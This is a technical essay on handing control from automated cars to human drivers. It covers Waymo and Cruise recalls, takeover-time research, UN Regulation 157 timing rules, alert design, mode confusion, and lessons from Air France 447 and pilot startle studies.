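Waymo's 2026 recalls document similar trouble on public roads. In April, its driverless cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

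By June 29, Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars that could operate without a driver. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded its remote staff's ability to help a car that had entered a zone. But between October 1 and November 6, its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a later filing recording another software update on November 6. Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes.

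California's regulator banned Waymo's driverless freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed lanes, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A system can be very good at ordinary driving and still fail repeatedly in the same unusual situation.

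Temporary instructions from people cause similar problems. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to overtake one. Hogan was confused by his first roadblock too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A separate recall concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo completed the software update for that recall on November 6.

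An earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered cars that, on faster roads, could detect a flooded lane and slow down but might not stop. A monitor that checks only for low confidence could miss this failure, because the software may have identified the water correctly and chosen the wrong response. It could also miss a closed lane that the software has confidently classified as open. In either case, the car may not contact remote staff.

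Researchers have not found a reliable way to tell a dangerous unfamiliar situation from a harmless one. Almost every street scene is new in some respect, so a monitor that reacted to novelty alone would produce constant false alarms. Researchers also cannot directly measure how often a monitor misses situations that nobody has thought to test. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered conditions to make them more robust, but developers still have to choose the alterations.

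Until someone solves this, restricting the operating conditions protects people more dependably. As an interim measure against the flooding problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. At the end of November, it still had no permanent remedy for closed freeway lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude substitute, but it works even when the software cannot recognise a closed lane.

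## Setting the time allowed and what happens when nobody responds

A system that has detected a problem in time still has to keep the car safe until someone takes over. Its designers must decide how long the car should wait and what it will do if nobody responds. They need to make these decisions together, because any time limit that suits most drivers will be too short for a few.

### How long drivers take

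In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of cars at Level 2 or above. The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. These are group means, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, as Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020).

Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They also responded faster if they had no handheld device or visual task, and if the request included sound or vibration. Zhang and colleagues found that age had no consistent effect.

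Takeover times recorded on real roads are shorter. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed data from companies testing automated cars in California between 2014 and 2017. Across 1,143 disengagements, the mean takeover times of four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from the same data, less than half the average Zhang's team found.

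Most of this gap probably comes from what the drivers were doing. The Californian drivers were supposed to watch the road and be ready for the software to fail. Many simulator participants were busy with something else, most often a game, as a Level 3 driver might be.

Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that even drivers with no other activity completed the takeover faster in a real car than in a simulator, averaging 3.08 seconds compared with 4.56. Real danger may make people hurry, and they can feel a real car move.

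Simulator studies can also underestimate how long drivers need to take over. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 such studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found shorter takeover times in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave participants nothing else to do. Participants also get more practice than car owners, which makes them faster. A participant may take over nine times in one session, while an owner might go months between requests.

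Neither set of figures covers an ordinary owner who has watched films on the motorway for weeks without being interrupted. The road figures are the less useful set for designing a Level 3 system, even though they come from real traffic, because the drivers in them were already paying attention.

### How many drivers need longer

An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most when setting a time limit. According to the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a minority taking far longer. Researchers often model such data with a lognormal distribution, which assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. This rules out negative times and allows a long tail of slow ones.

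An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which the review includes, provides numbers for an example. Young drivers in dense traffic, with no other task, had a mean takeover time of 3.52 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.17. The two parameters of the lognormal distribution are then

σ² = ln(1 + (1.17 ÷ 3.52)²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324

μ = ln(3.52) − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.206.

The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is the area under a standard bell curve above *z* = (ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ.

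- For 7 seconds, *z* ≈ 2.29, so about 1.1% of drivers need longer.
- For 10 seconds, *z* ≈ 3.39, so about 0.035% need longer, or 3 or 4 in 10,000.

The second result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, only one or two drivers in 100 million would need more than ten seconds. A designer who wrongly assumed a bell curve could underestimate the number of late responses by a factor of more than 10,000.

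Even the lognormal result is an extrapolation, because Körber's drivers had a time budget of seven seconds and the experiment provides almost no information about longer times. It also provides little information about someone who has fallen asleep or become ill, since they may never respond.

When conditions slow drivers down, the share with very long takeover times grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times are highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times more variable. If the mean and standard deviation in the example both rose by half, about 1.6% of drivers would need more than ten seconds, over 40 times as many as before.

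In those ten seconds, a car covers 361 metres at 130 km/h, more than twice the 167 metres it covers at 60 km/h.

### How much time is enough

A driver who makes a first input just as the time budget runs out has no time left to steer around anything. Liang and colleagues therefore propose building the budget from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver takes over. It also allows for a driver who is slower than predicted. One estimate of its size came from subtracting the takeover times in earlier studies from the time budgets those studies recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

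For the dense-traffic example, this gives 3.52 + 6.00, or about 9.5 seconds. A driver who needed seven seconds would have 2.5 seconds left, compared with none under a seven-second budget.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time, which makes it harder to calculate how much time to allow. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds took over in 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers given seven seconds took 2.89. The drivers given seven seconds used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds to respond and had the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Soares and colleagues found the same tendency across simulator studies.

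The review describes the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. With too little time, drivers brake and steer abruptly or crash. Results improve as the budget grows, then level off, and eventually decline a little because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

The evidence for the rising side of this curve is much better than for the falling side. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, with little gain in safety beyond that. But Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative sketch and don't say where it peaks.

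They also expect the decline to be gentle, because it comes more from inefficiency and annoyance than from danger. A time budget that is too short can cause a crash, so a designer who is unsure should choose a longer one. The car can make a long budget more convincing by showing the driver the reason for the request, such as a motorway exit two kilometres ahead.

### A first input is not stable control

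Takeover time ends with the first deliberate input, so it leaves out the time a driver needs to steady the car.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied the period after a takeover in two simulator experiments. They divided this period into two-second windows and checked when the driver's measurements stopped changing from one window to the next. Steering and speed settled after eight to ten seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of stress, was still changing in the last window, which began twelve seconds after the takeover.

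In the earlier research that Gruden and colleagues reviewed, drivers had an average of six seconds between the request and the hazard, so many would have reached the hazard before their driving settled. Adding eight to ten seconds to the 3.52-second mean from the dense-traffic example gives roughly 12 to 14 seconds from request to settled driving. This estimate is rough because it combines different experiments, but it is longer than any time budget in common use.

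In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favarò, Eurich and colleagues measured how far a car can stray in the first few seconds after a handover. They put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car that handed back control in an S-shaped bend, without warning and for no reason the drivers could see. The drivers had instructions to watch the road and stay in their lane.

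The car left its lane unintentionally in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The average maximum drift was 3 feet (0.9 metres) at 55 mph and 6.5 feet (2 metres) at 65 mph. Most people (78%) steered and accelerated instead of braking, and about a third of them later wrongly remembered braking.

This handover was unusually harsh because the car stopped steering in a bend just as it raised the alert. A system that keeps driving through the time budget would avoid much of the drift. But the participants' mistaken memories are a problem for any system, because a manufacturer that relies on drivers' accounts could conclude that its handovers work well even when cars are leaving their lanes.

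### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes these considerations legal requirements for Level 3 motorway systems. It covers "automated lane keeping systems" on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. In January 2023, the speed limit for these systems rose from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

When the car issues a takeover request, or transition demand, the following sequence begins.

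| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, add sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger and include vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
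| After stopping | Stay still until a person moves the car manually |

The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. The car may slow down while it waits, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane. The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum.

When the car must issue the request depends on the cause. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must leave enough room to wait, carry out the manoeuvre and stop before that point. If it waits ten seconds at a constant speed and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h. Moving to the hard shoulder could take longer.

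For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver less than ten seconds to respond. If the sensors first detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in about 5.5 seconds.

The regulation requires the system to prevent that collision without relying on the driver. The system must stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. From 130 km/h, stopping within 200 metres takes steady braking at about 3.3 m/s². If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

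The car starts to brake when the regulation's ten seconds run out, whereas the time budget in most experiments ends at an obstacle. On the lognormal estimate, 3 or 4 in every 10,000 handovers would end with an unnecessary stop on a motorway, but none of them need end in a crash. A fleet with a million such handovers a year would have about 350 of these stops.

### Ending the automation safely

Under the United Nations regulation, a driver can end a transition demand by holding the wheel and overriding the system through steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel alone is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors.

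Neither route requires stable driving. A driver could hold the wheel, look ahead and still need another ten seconds to settle. The regulation allows but does not require the car to reduce its steering support gradually after the handover. Emergency braking must remain available. Given how long drivers take to settle, there is a good case for making the gradual reduction compulsory, provided drivers can easily override it and know they are in charge.

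If Britain also made ten seconds the minimum under its own Act, nearly all attentive drivers would probably have time to make a first input to the controls, but many could become legally responsible before they were driving normally.

### When the car cannot wait

If the automated system or the vehicle fails severely, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, without the minimum wait. The regulation's examples of severe vehicle failures are a loss of power, a braking failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe system failure could involve an essential part such as an electronic control unit. The loss of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe.

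The exception is sensible, since a car that is losing its brakes should not spend ten seconds at full speed waiting for the driver to respond. But it leaves the driver with no guaranteed time in some of the most difficult handovers. The fault may also make the manoeuvre itself less effective.

The manufacturer must declare which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre. Anyone assessing a system should ask for that list, an estimate of how often each failure happens, and evidence that the backup equipment can still stop the car. If a manufacturer put common faults on the list, the ten-second minimum would be almost meaningless.

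The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, and governments have continued to amend it. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* lists changes to lane changing and terminology but none to the timing of a handover. A later proposal would exempt systems that regulators approve under the broader UN rules of 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments*.

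### Where the car should stop

A minimum risk manoeuvre should leave the car in its minimal risk condition. The safest available place to stop depends on the road, the traffic and the fault. The regulation lists possible stopping places, including the car's own lane, the slowest lane, the hard shoulder and the ground beside the road.

| Where the car stops | What the car needs | What can still go wrong |
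|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Working brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic behind may hit it, and passengers may step out among moving vehicles |
| On the hard shoulder | Sensors covering the sides and rear, a gap in the traffic and a clear shoulder | It may collide while changing lanes, stick out into the road or block an emergency vehicle |
| Off the road, such as in a refuge area | The same equipment, a suitable place to stop and time to reach it | It has to drive further with a possible fault, and the ground may be soft or occupied |

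Stopping in the lane requires the least equipment, so it is often the only choice after a serious fault. It is most dangerous on a fast, busy road, so the regulation allows a system to drive above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Such a car may still stop in its lane if moving over would be more dangerous.

The regulation allows somewhat riskier lane changes during a minimum risk manoeuvre than in ordinary driving. In a normal lane change, the car must not make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.0 m/s², unless local traffic rules are more specific. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7 m/s². It may also leave a smaller gap when moving to the shoulder or towards a slower lane.

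In most cases the vehicle must wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before changing lanes. It may change lanes sooner if, for example, the shoulder is about to end.

The reason for stopping should influence where the car stops. If the driver has fallen asleep but the car is working normally, it has time to continue to a refuge area, which is likely to be safer than stopping among lorries. If the car can no longer detect what is behind it, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping where it is, so always aiming for the shoulder could increase the danger.

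### The Cruise collision

A collision in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk can injure someone. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi could not stop in time and also hit her, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalling 950 Driverless Cars After Pedestrian Dragged in Crash* (2023).

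The taxi then tried to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian forward and stopped on top of her, as Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported. Emergency crews freed her and took her to a trauma centre.

Cruise had designed its cars to reduce "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, according to the recall documents that NHTSA published. Pulling over often does this, because a damaged car in a live lane can cause another crash, but it was the wrong response in this case. Cruise told the agency that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

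The company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. Krisher (2023) reported that the update would keep the cars still in similar cases. NHTSA's general reason for the recall was that further movement after a crash can worsen an injury or cause another collision.

A fallback manoeuvre needs its own failure detection. After a collision, the car has to judge what it has hit and whether anyone is in front of it or underneath it before it moves again. A mistake at this stage can be as serious as the one that started the emergency, and testing the manoeuvre only on a clear road would not reveal such mistakes.

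A car that has scraped a barrier on a motorway may protect its passengers by moving to the shoulder, so cars should not always stay still after a collision. A better rule is to stay still after any impact that could have involved a person, and to move only when the car has good evidence that the way is clear and that nobody is trapped. This would block some lanes after minor collisions, but that is easier to accept than dragging someone.

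Regulation 157 requires a car to respond to a collision as traffic law demands, for example by stopping, if a competent and careful driver could be expected to notice it. This standard is sensible, but a car can meet it only if its sensors and software recognise what has happened. The regulation did not apply to Cruise's taxis, which drove on American city streets.

### Adjusting the time to the driver

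A fixed time budget gives an alert driver on an empty road the same time to take over as a distracted driver in heavy traffic. With an adaptive budget, the car would predict how long that driver needs in that situation, add a buffer, and issue the takeover request early enough to allow the full time.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) presents a rule of this kind, based on a simulator experiment with 57 drivers. Each driver took control nine times at 100 km/h to avoid a crash ahead, across three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. The time budget was always seven seconds, and nobody had an accident.

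Denser traffic made drivers less satisfied and made them brake and steer more abruptly. Takeovers went best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first input. Drivers generally said they would have liked more than seven seconds.

The resulting rule adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Its average error in matching the drivers' preferred budgets was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget.

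That is a modest improvement over a weak baseline, since most drivers had already said that seven seconds was too short. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds might have matched their preferences just as well. The test also used the same drivers whose preferences shaped the rule, and none of them experienced an adaptive budget.

Because everyone had seven seconds to take over, a driver could have a buffer of five or six seconds only by taking over within one or two. The best results may therefore reflect fast drivers or easy situations rather than the buffer itself. To find out what a longer buffer does, researchers would have to give different buffers to similar drivers. The experiment also could not detect harm from buffers longer than seven seconds, because nobody had one.

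Under this rule, the total time allowed drops by almost a second when the expected takeover time passes three seconds. A driver whom the car expects to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slower driver whom it expects to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Liang and colleagues also fitted a smooth formula to the preferences. It would avoid this problem because the budget rises steadily with takeover time.

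Before relying on adaptive budgets, a manufacturer would need evidence that the predictions work for the slowest drivers, because a model can be accurate on average and still badly underestimate the time an exhausted driver needs. Cameras that track a driver's gaze might help, but the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues is inconsistent about them. Its text describes such signals as ready for use, while its table rates the evidence as emerging.

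The manufacturer would also have to show that drivers don't respond more slowly once they learn that the car usually allows extra time. This is a reasonable concern because drivers in Gold's study used part of any additional time to respond later. If the car allowed more time based on a driver's behaviour last month, the driver could start responding later, which would make the car's prediction wrong.

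Under Regulation 157, an adaptive budget could lengthen the ten-second wait but could shorten it only after a severe failure. The rule from the simulator gives most drivers less than ten seconds, so it would not change their wait. The car could give extra warning only of events it knows about in advance, because it must announce unexpected ones immediately.

The most useful trial would compare an adaptive time budget with a generous fixed one, perhaps 15 seconds, for planned events such as motorway exits. Participants would need to use each for weeks on real roads, with long gaps between takeover requests. If the slowest drivers did no better with the adaptive system, a manufacturer would have little reason to choose it over the simpler fixed one.

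## Designing the request for help

A generous time budget does little to help a driver who misses the request or doesn't understand it. The designer has to choose which senses to alert, what information to give the driver, whether to send an early notice first, and how to transfer control.

### Lights, sounds and vibration

A car can alert its driver with lights or text, with tones or speech, or by vibrating the seat or wheel. *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions* (Yoon, Kim and Ji, 2019) compared these channels, alone and combined, in a driving simulator. Liang and colleagues list the mean takeover times for drivers who were on the phone or watching a video when the request came.

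| Alert | On the phone | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded faster to every pair of channels than to any single channel, and using all three brought no further improvement. Response times to the slowest and fastest combinations differed by about half a second, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 17 metres. Individual drivers varied more than that, with standard deviations of around a second, so the exact order of the combinations means little.

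Yoon and colleagues report that participants who were talking on the phone or using a smartphone sometimes failed to take over after a purely visual request. These failures are worse than slow responses, but average takeover times don't include them, so the top row of the table may make visual alerts look better than they are.

However, another experiment from 2019 found slower responses to sound than to visual signals or vibration. A car can rarely detect which sense its driver is using, and the driver may be deaf, wearing headphones or looking down at a book. Alerting two senses is an easy precaution against choosing the wrong one.

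A pooled analysis of 51 studies linked takeover alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, to times about 15% shorter. It also linked each increase in traffic volume to takeovers about 11% faster, but experiments that varied traffic directly have found the opposite. In Körber's experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, 36% longer. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a similar result from Gold and colleagues (2016), whose drivers also took over less well in traffic.

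The experiments are better evidence of how traffic affects takeover time, because they changed the traffic and kept the alert and the hazard the same. The pooled analysis compared studies that differed in many ways, and those with heavy traffic may also have had better alerts or more obvious hazards. Drivers may also watch a busy road more closely, which would make them quicker. Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, so in dense traffic it is short for a driver who brakes at once and long for one who looks for a gap before steering.

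The pooled analysis also linked shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, and to a moderate increase in crashes. Designers therefore shouldn't give drivers less time because traffic is heavy, even if heavy traffic makes them respond sooner.

### What the request should tell the driver

A driver needs to know what to do, how long they have and what is wrong, preferably in that order. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, "The front camera has failed because of ice" takes 3.2 seconds. Zhang's average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, so many drivers will have started to act before they hear a "please take over" at the end of that sentence. "Take over" takes less than a second. One of the spoken messages in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) begins with "Take over" and then gives details of the situation.

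Speeding up speech is a poor way to shorten a request for help. *Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes an experiment in which drivers played a game and received a text message accompanied by different sounds. Drivers performed best with ordinary speech and earcons, which are short tones with a learned meaning, and also liked these most. Spearcons, which are spoken phrases compressed until they barely sound like speech, came last.

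Giving a reason can make a request more believable and direct the driver's attention. "Lane closed ahead" tells the driver where to look, but "Sensor fault" gives no such direction, and a driver who tries to work out which sensor has failed loses time they need for watching the road. The car can also get the reason wrong. A sensible rule is to include a reason in the urgent request only if it changes what the driver should do, and to leave the diagnosis until the car is stable or has stopped.

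The time left before the driver must take over is easier to show on a display, for example as a shrinking bar, than to announce aloud. If the car cannot estimate that time, it should omit the bar, because a false countdown could lead the driver to wait.

### An early notice or a single alarm

When a handover is planned, the car can prepare the driver before requesting a takeover. Holländer and Pfleging studied a two-stage design for this in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*. A countdown or a moving bar first appeared while the driver was using a phone or the car's central screen. The takeover request came later, with a sound and a warning in the head-up display.

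Splitting the message this way may keep drivers from dismissing an early request as a false alarm, because the notice doesn't require them to act. They can finish a sentence, put the phone away and look at the traffic. An unnecessary notice also does little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify one.

A takeover request must be hard to confuse with a signal that only gives information. *Buzz Buzz*, a paper on vibrations that tell drivers about road conditions, suggests using only one channel for information that needs no response, because takeover requests usually combine several. A designer could reserve the combination of sound and vibration for requests that the driver must obey.

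Staging the request has a drawback if drivers learn to ignore the notice and wait for the alarm. A sudden fault also leaves no time for a notice, so the urgent request has to work for someone who hasn't had one.

### Switching over or fading out

Most handovers transfer control all at once. In the simulator used for *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, pressing the brake pedal immediately disengaged the automation and gave the driver control of both steering and speed. This makes it clear whether the person or the system is in control at any moment, but the driver gets the whole task before they are ready, as happened to the drivers who drifted out of their lane in Favarò's experiment.

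The alternative is shared control, in which the driver and the system steer together for a few seconds while the system's contribution fades. A simple version is

steering = (1 − *s*) × driver's input + *s* × system's input,

where *s* falls from 1 to 0. Suppose that halfway through the fade the driver turns the wheel far enough for a 10-degree turn, while the system's command is to go straight. The car steers 5 degrees. The driver, finding this too little, turns the wheel further, and as *s* continues to fall the same wheel position produces a sharper turn than they intended. A badly timed fade could cause the swerve it was meant to prevent, so the driver must be able to override it easily.

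Gruden's drivers needed eight to ten seconds to settle, so several seconds of support seem worthwhile. That experiment and Favarò's both show the problem, but neither tested whether fading out the support solves it. A fair trial would put similar drivers through the same bend with each method and measure how far they drift after the support has gone completely.

A fade also requires a system that can still steer properly. If the system has lost track of the lane, blending its commands with the driver's makes the driver's steering worse. Shared control suits a planned exit or a closed lane that the car has detected correctly, but it is a bad choice when the steering system has failed.

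### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a mistake about what an automated system is doing, including whether it is in control. A driver might press the brake, assume this has switched everything off, and then turn the wheel against a system that is still steering. They might also rest their hands on the wheel and believe the car is steering after it has stopped doing so. The second mistake is usually more dangerous, because nobody is steering.

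Adding features creates more opportunities for error. A car that offers manual driving, speed control alone, supervised steering and eyes-off driving has four modes and twelve possible changes between them. Some of those changes happen automatically, and the driver may not notice them.

Designers can reduce the risk by showing the current mode in one fixed place and describing the driver's duty instead of the feature. "You are steering" is harder to misread than a green icon with a brand name. A sound should accompany every change, including those the driver started, and no feature should switch itself back on. Pilots state their duty aloud by announcing "I have the controls". A co-pilot on Air France flight 447 said this when the autopilot disconnected, so he knew that he was flying, but neither pilot seems to have understood how the aircraft's behaviour had changed.

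### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate the aircraft's speed. The speed readings fell and became inconsistent, so the autopilot and then the system that controls engine thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and a pilot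 recovers by lowering the nose.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot takes control and soon begins to raise the nose |
| About 4 | The stall warning begins to sound, but only briefly |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13 to 20 | He reads out messages from the warning display in no clear order |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers; the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
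| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 97 | The captain returns, and the warning stops soon afterwards although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The warning display listed the effects of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. No message identified the speed readings as the cause, even though several of the aircraft's systems had detected the problem with them. The display also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. New messages kept replacing old ones, and one co-pilot lost time reading them while his colleague put the aircraft into a steep climb.

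The crew probably needed an instruction to hold a particular nose angle and thrust, as well as a diagnosis. The co-pilots noticed the missing speeds within 11 seconds but did not call for the procedure that covers them, and crews in earlier incidents had generally not applied the emergency manoeuvre for this fault either. A message that named the fault might have helped, and the BEA recommended that regulators study one.

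The pilots never mentioned the stall warning. Its first bursts were short enough to seem false, and crews in earlier incidents had dismissed such warnings as irrelevant. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long warning began. No dedicated visual signal confirmed the stall. The pilots may have mistaken the shaking that comes before a stall for a sign of excessive speed, and a pilot who had not taken in the change of control law could have believed that the aircraft could not stall.

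Another instrument, the flight director, showed contrary guidance. It is a pair of green bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, but they came back several times in a different mode, without any action from the crew. Just before the long stall warning, they began indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA could not establish that the pilot followed them, but it recommended that regulators consider requiring crews to switch the bars back on deliberately.

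The stall warning also had a design flaw that made recovery harder. It stopped whenever the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air are unreliable in such slow airflow and could cause false alarms. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he then made the mistake of raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

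The crash also illustrates the danger of a partial handover. In alternate law, the computers still held the nose fairly steady, but the pilot had to correct every roll himself. The BEA thought he might have pulled back so strongly because he had trouble adapting to two kinds of control at once. Drivers could have a similar problem if a car gradually stops steering but keeps controlling its speed.

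### Startle and surprise

The BEA attributed the pilot's first excessive movements partly to startle, made worse by a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to a sudden threat, whereas surprise is the mental work of dealing with an event that does not fit one's expectations. An alarm can cause either without the other.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. In a moving simulator, 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure and a lightning strike, while pressing a button to show whether numbers they heard were odd or even. Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect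 after the analysis controlled for startle and the differences between scenarios, and neither reaction clearly affected accuracy.

The demands of flying affected response times more than startle did. Responses were 257 milliseconds slower in the engine failure than in a normal take-off, even after the researchers accounted for startle. The difference in response time between the lowest and highest startle ratings, one and five, was only 196 milliseconds. The pilots knew they were safe, so real fear may well have a larger effect. Even so, a designer may gain more by reducing what the person must do in the first few seconds than by softening the alarm. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the level of intensity or threat that triggers startle as an open question, so nobody can yet specify an alarm that is urgent but reliably avoids startling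 people.

Training can help, but the type of training matters. In one simulator test, eighteen Boeing 747 pilots responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training, but pilots find the same emergencies harder when they are unexpected. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught twelve airline pilots a routine called COOL: calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead with a plan. Another twelve practised without it.

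The COOL group met 59.6% of the criteria for good decisions, compared with 34.4% in the other group. Both groups were equally good at diagnosing the fault. But the COOL group met only 54.6% of the criteria for controlling the aircraft in the first moments, compared with 77.5% in the other group. When cargo slid to the tail and forced the nose up, five of the eight COOL pilots whose recordings showed the order of events started calling out readings before they had recovered, despite instructions to fly first. The routine looks risky when a pilot has only seconds to act, though useful when there are minutes to spare.

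Varied practice may prepare people better. In an experiment with 20 airline pilots, half practised engine and rudder failures in an unpredictable order, while the others knew what was coming. The first group took longer to identify the faults during practice but did better in a later surprise test. The test took place in the same session, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

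### A specification for one takeover request

Most car owners have had no such training, so the request has to leave them little to work out. Suppose a car is approaching the end of the motorway on which its system can operate. A good request could run as follows.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Two minutes before the request | Shows a countdown and "Motorway ends", with one soft tone |
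| Request | Plays a distinctive tone, says "Take over, motorway ends", shows the same words with the time left, and keeps driving |
| Four seconds later, if the driver has not responded | Adds vibration and makes the tone stronger |
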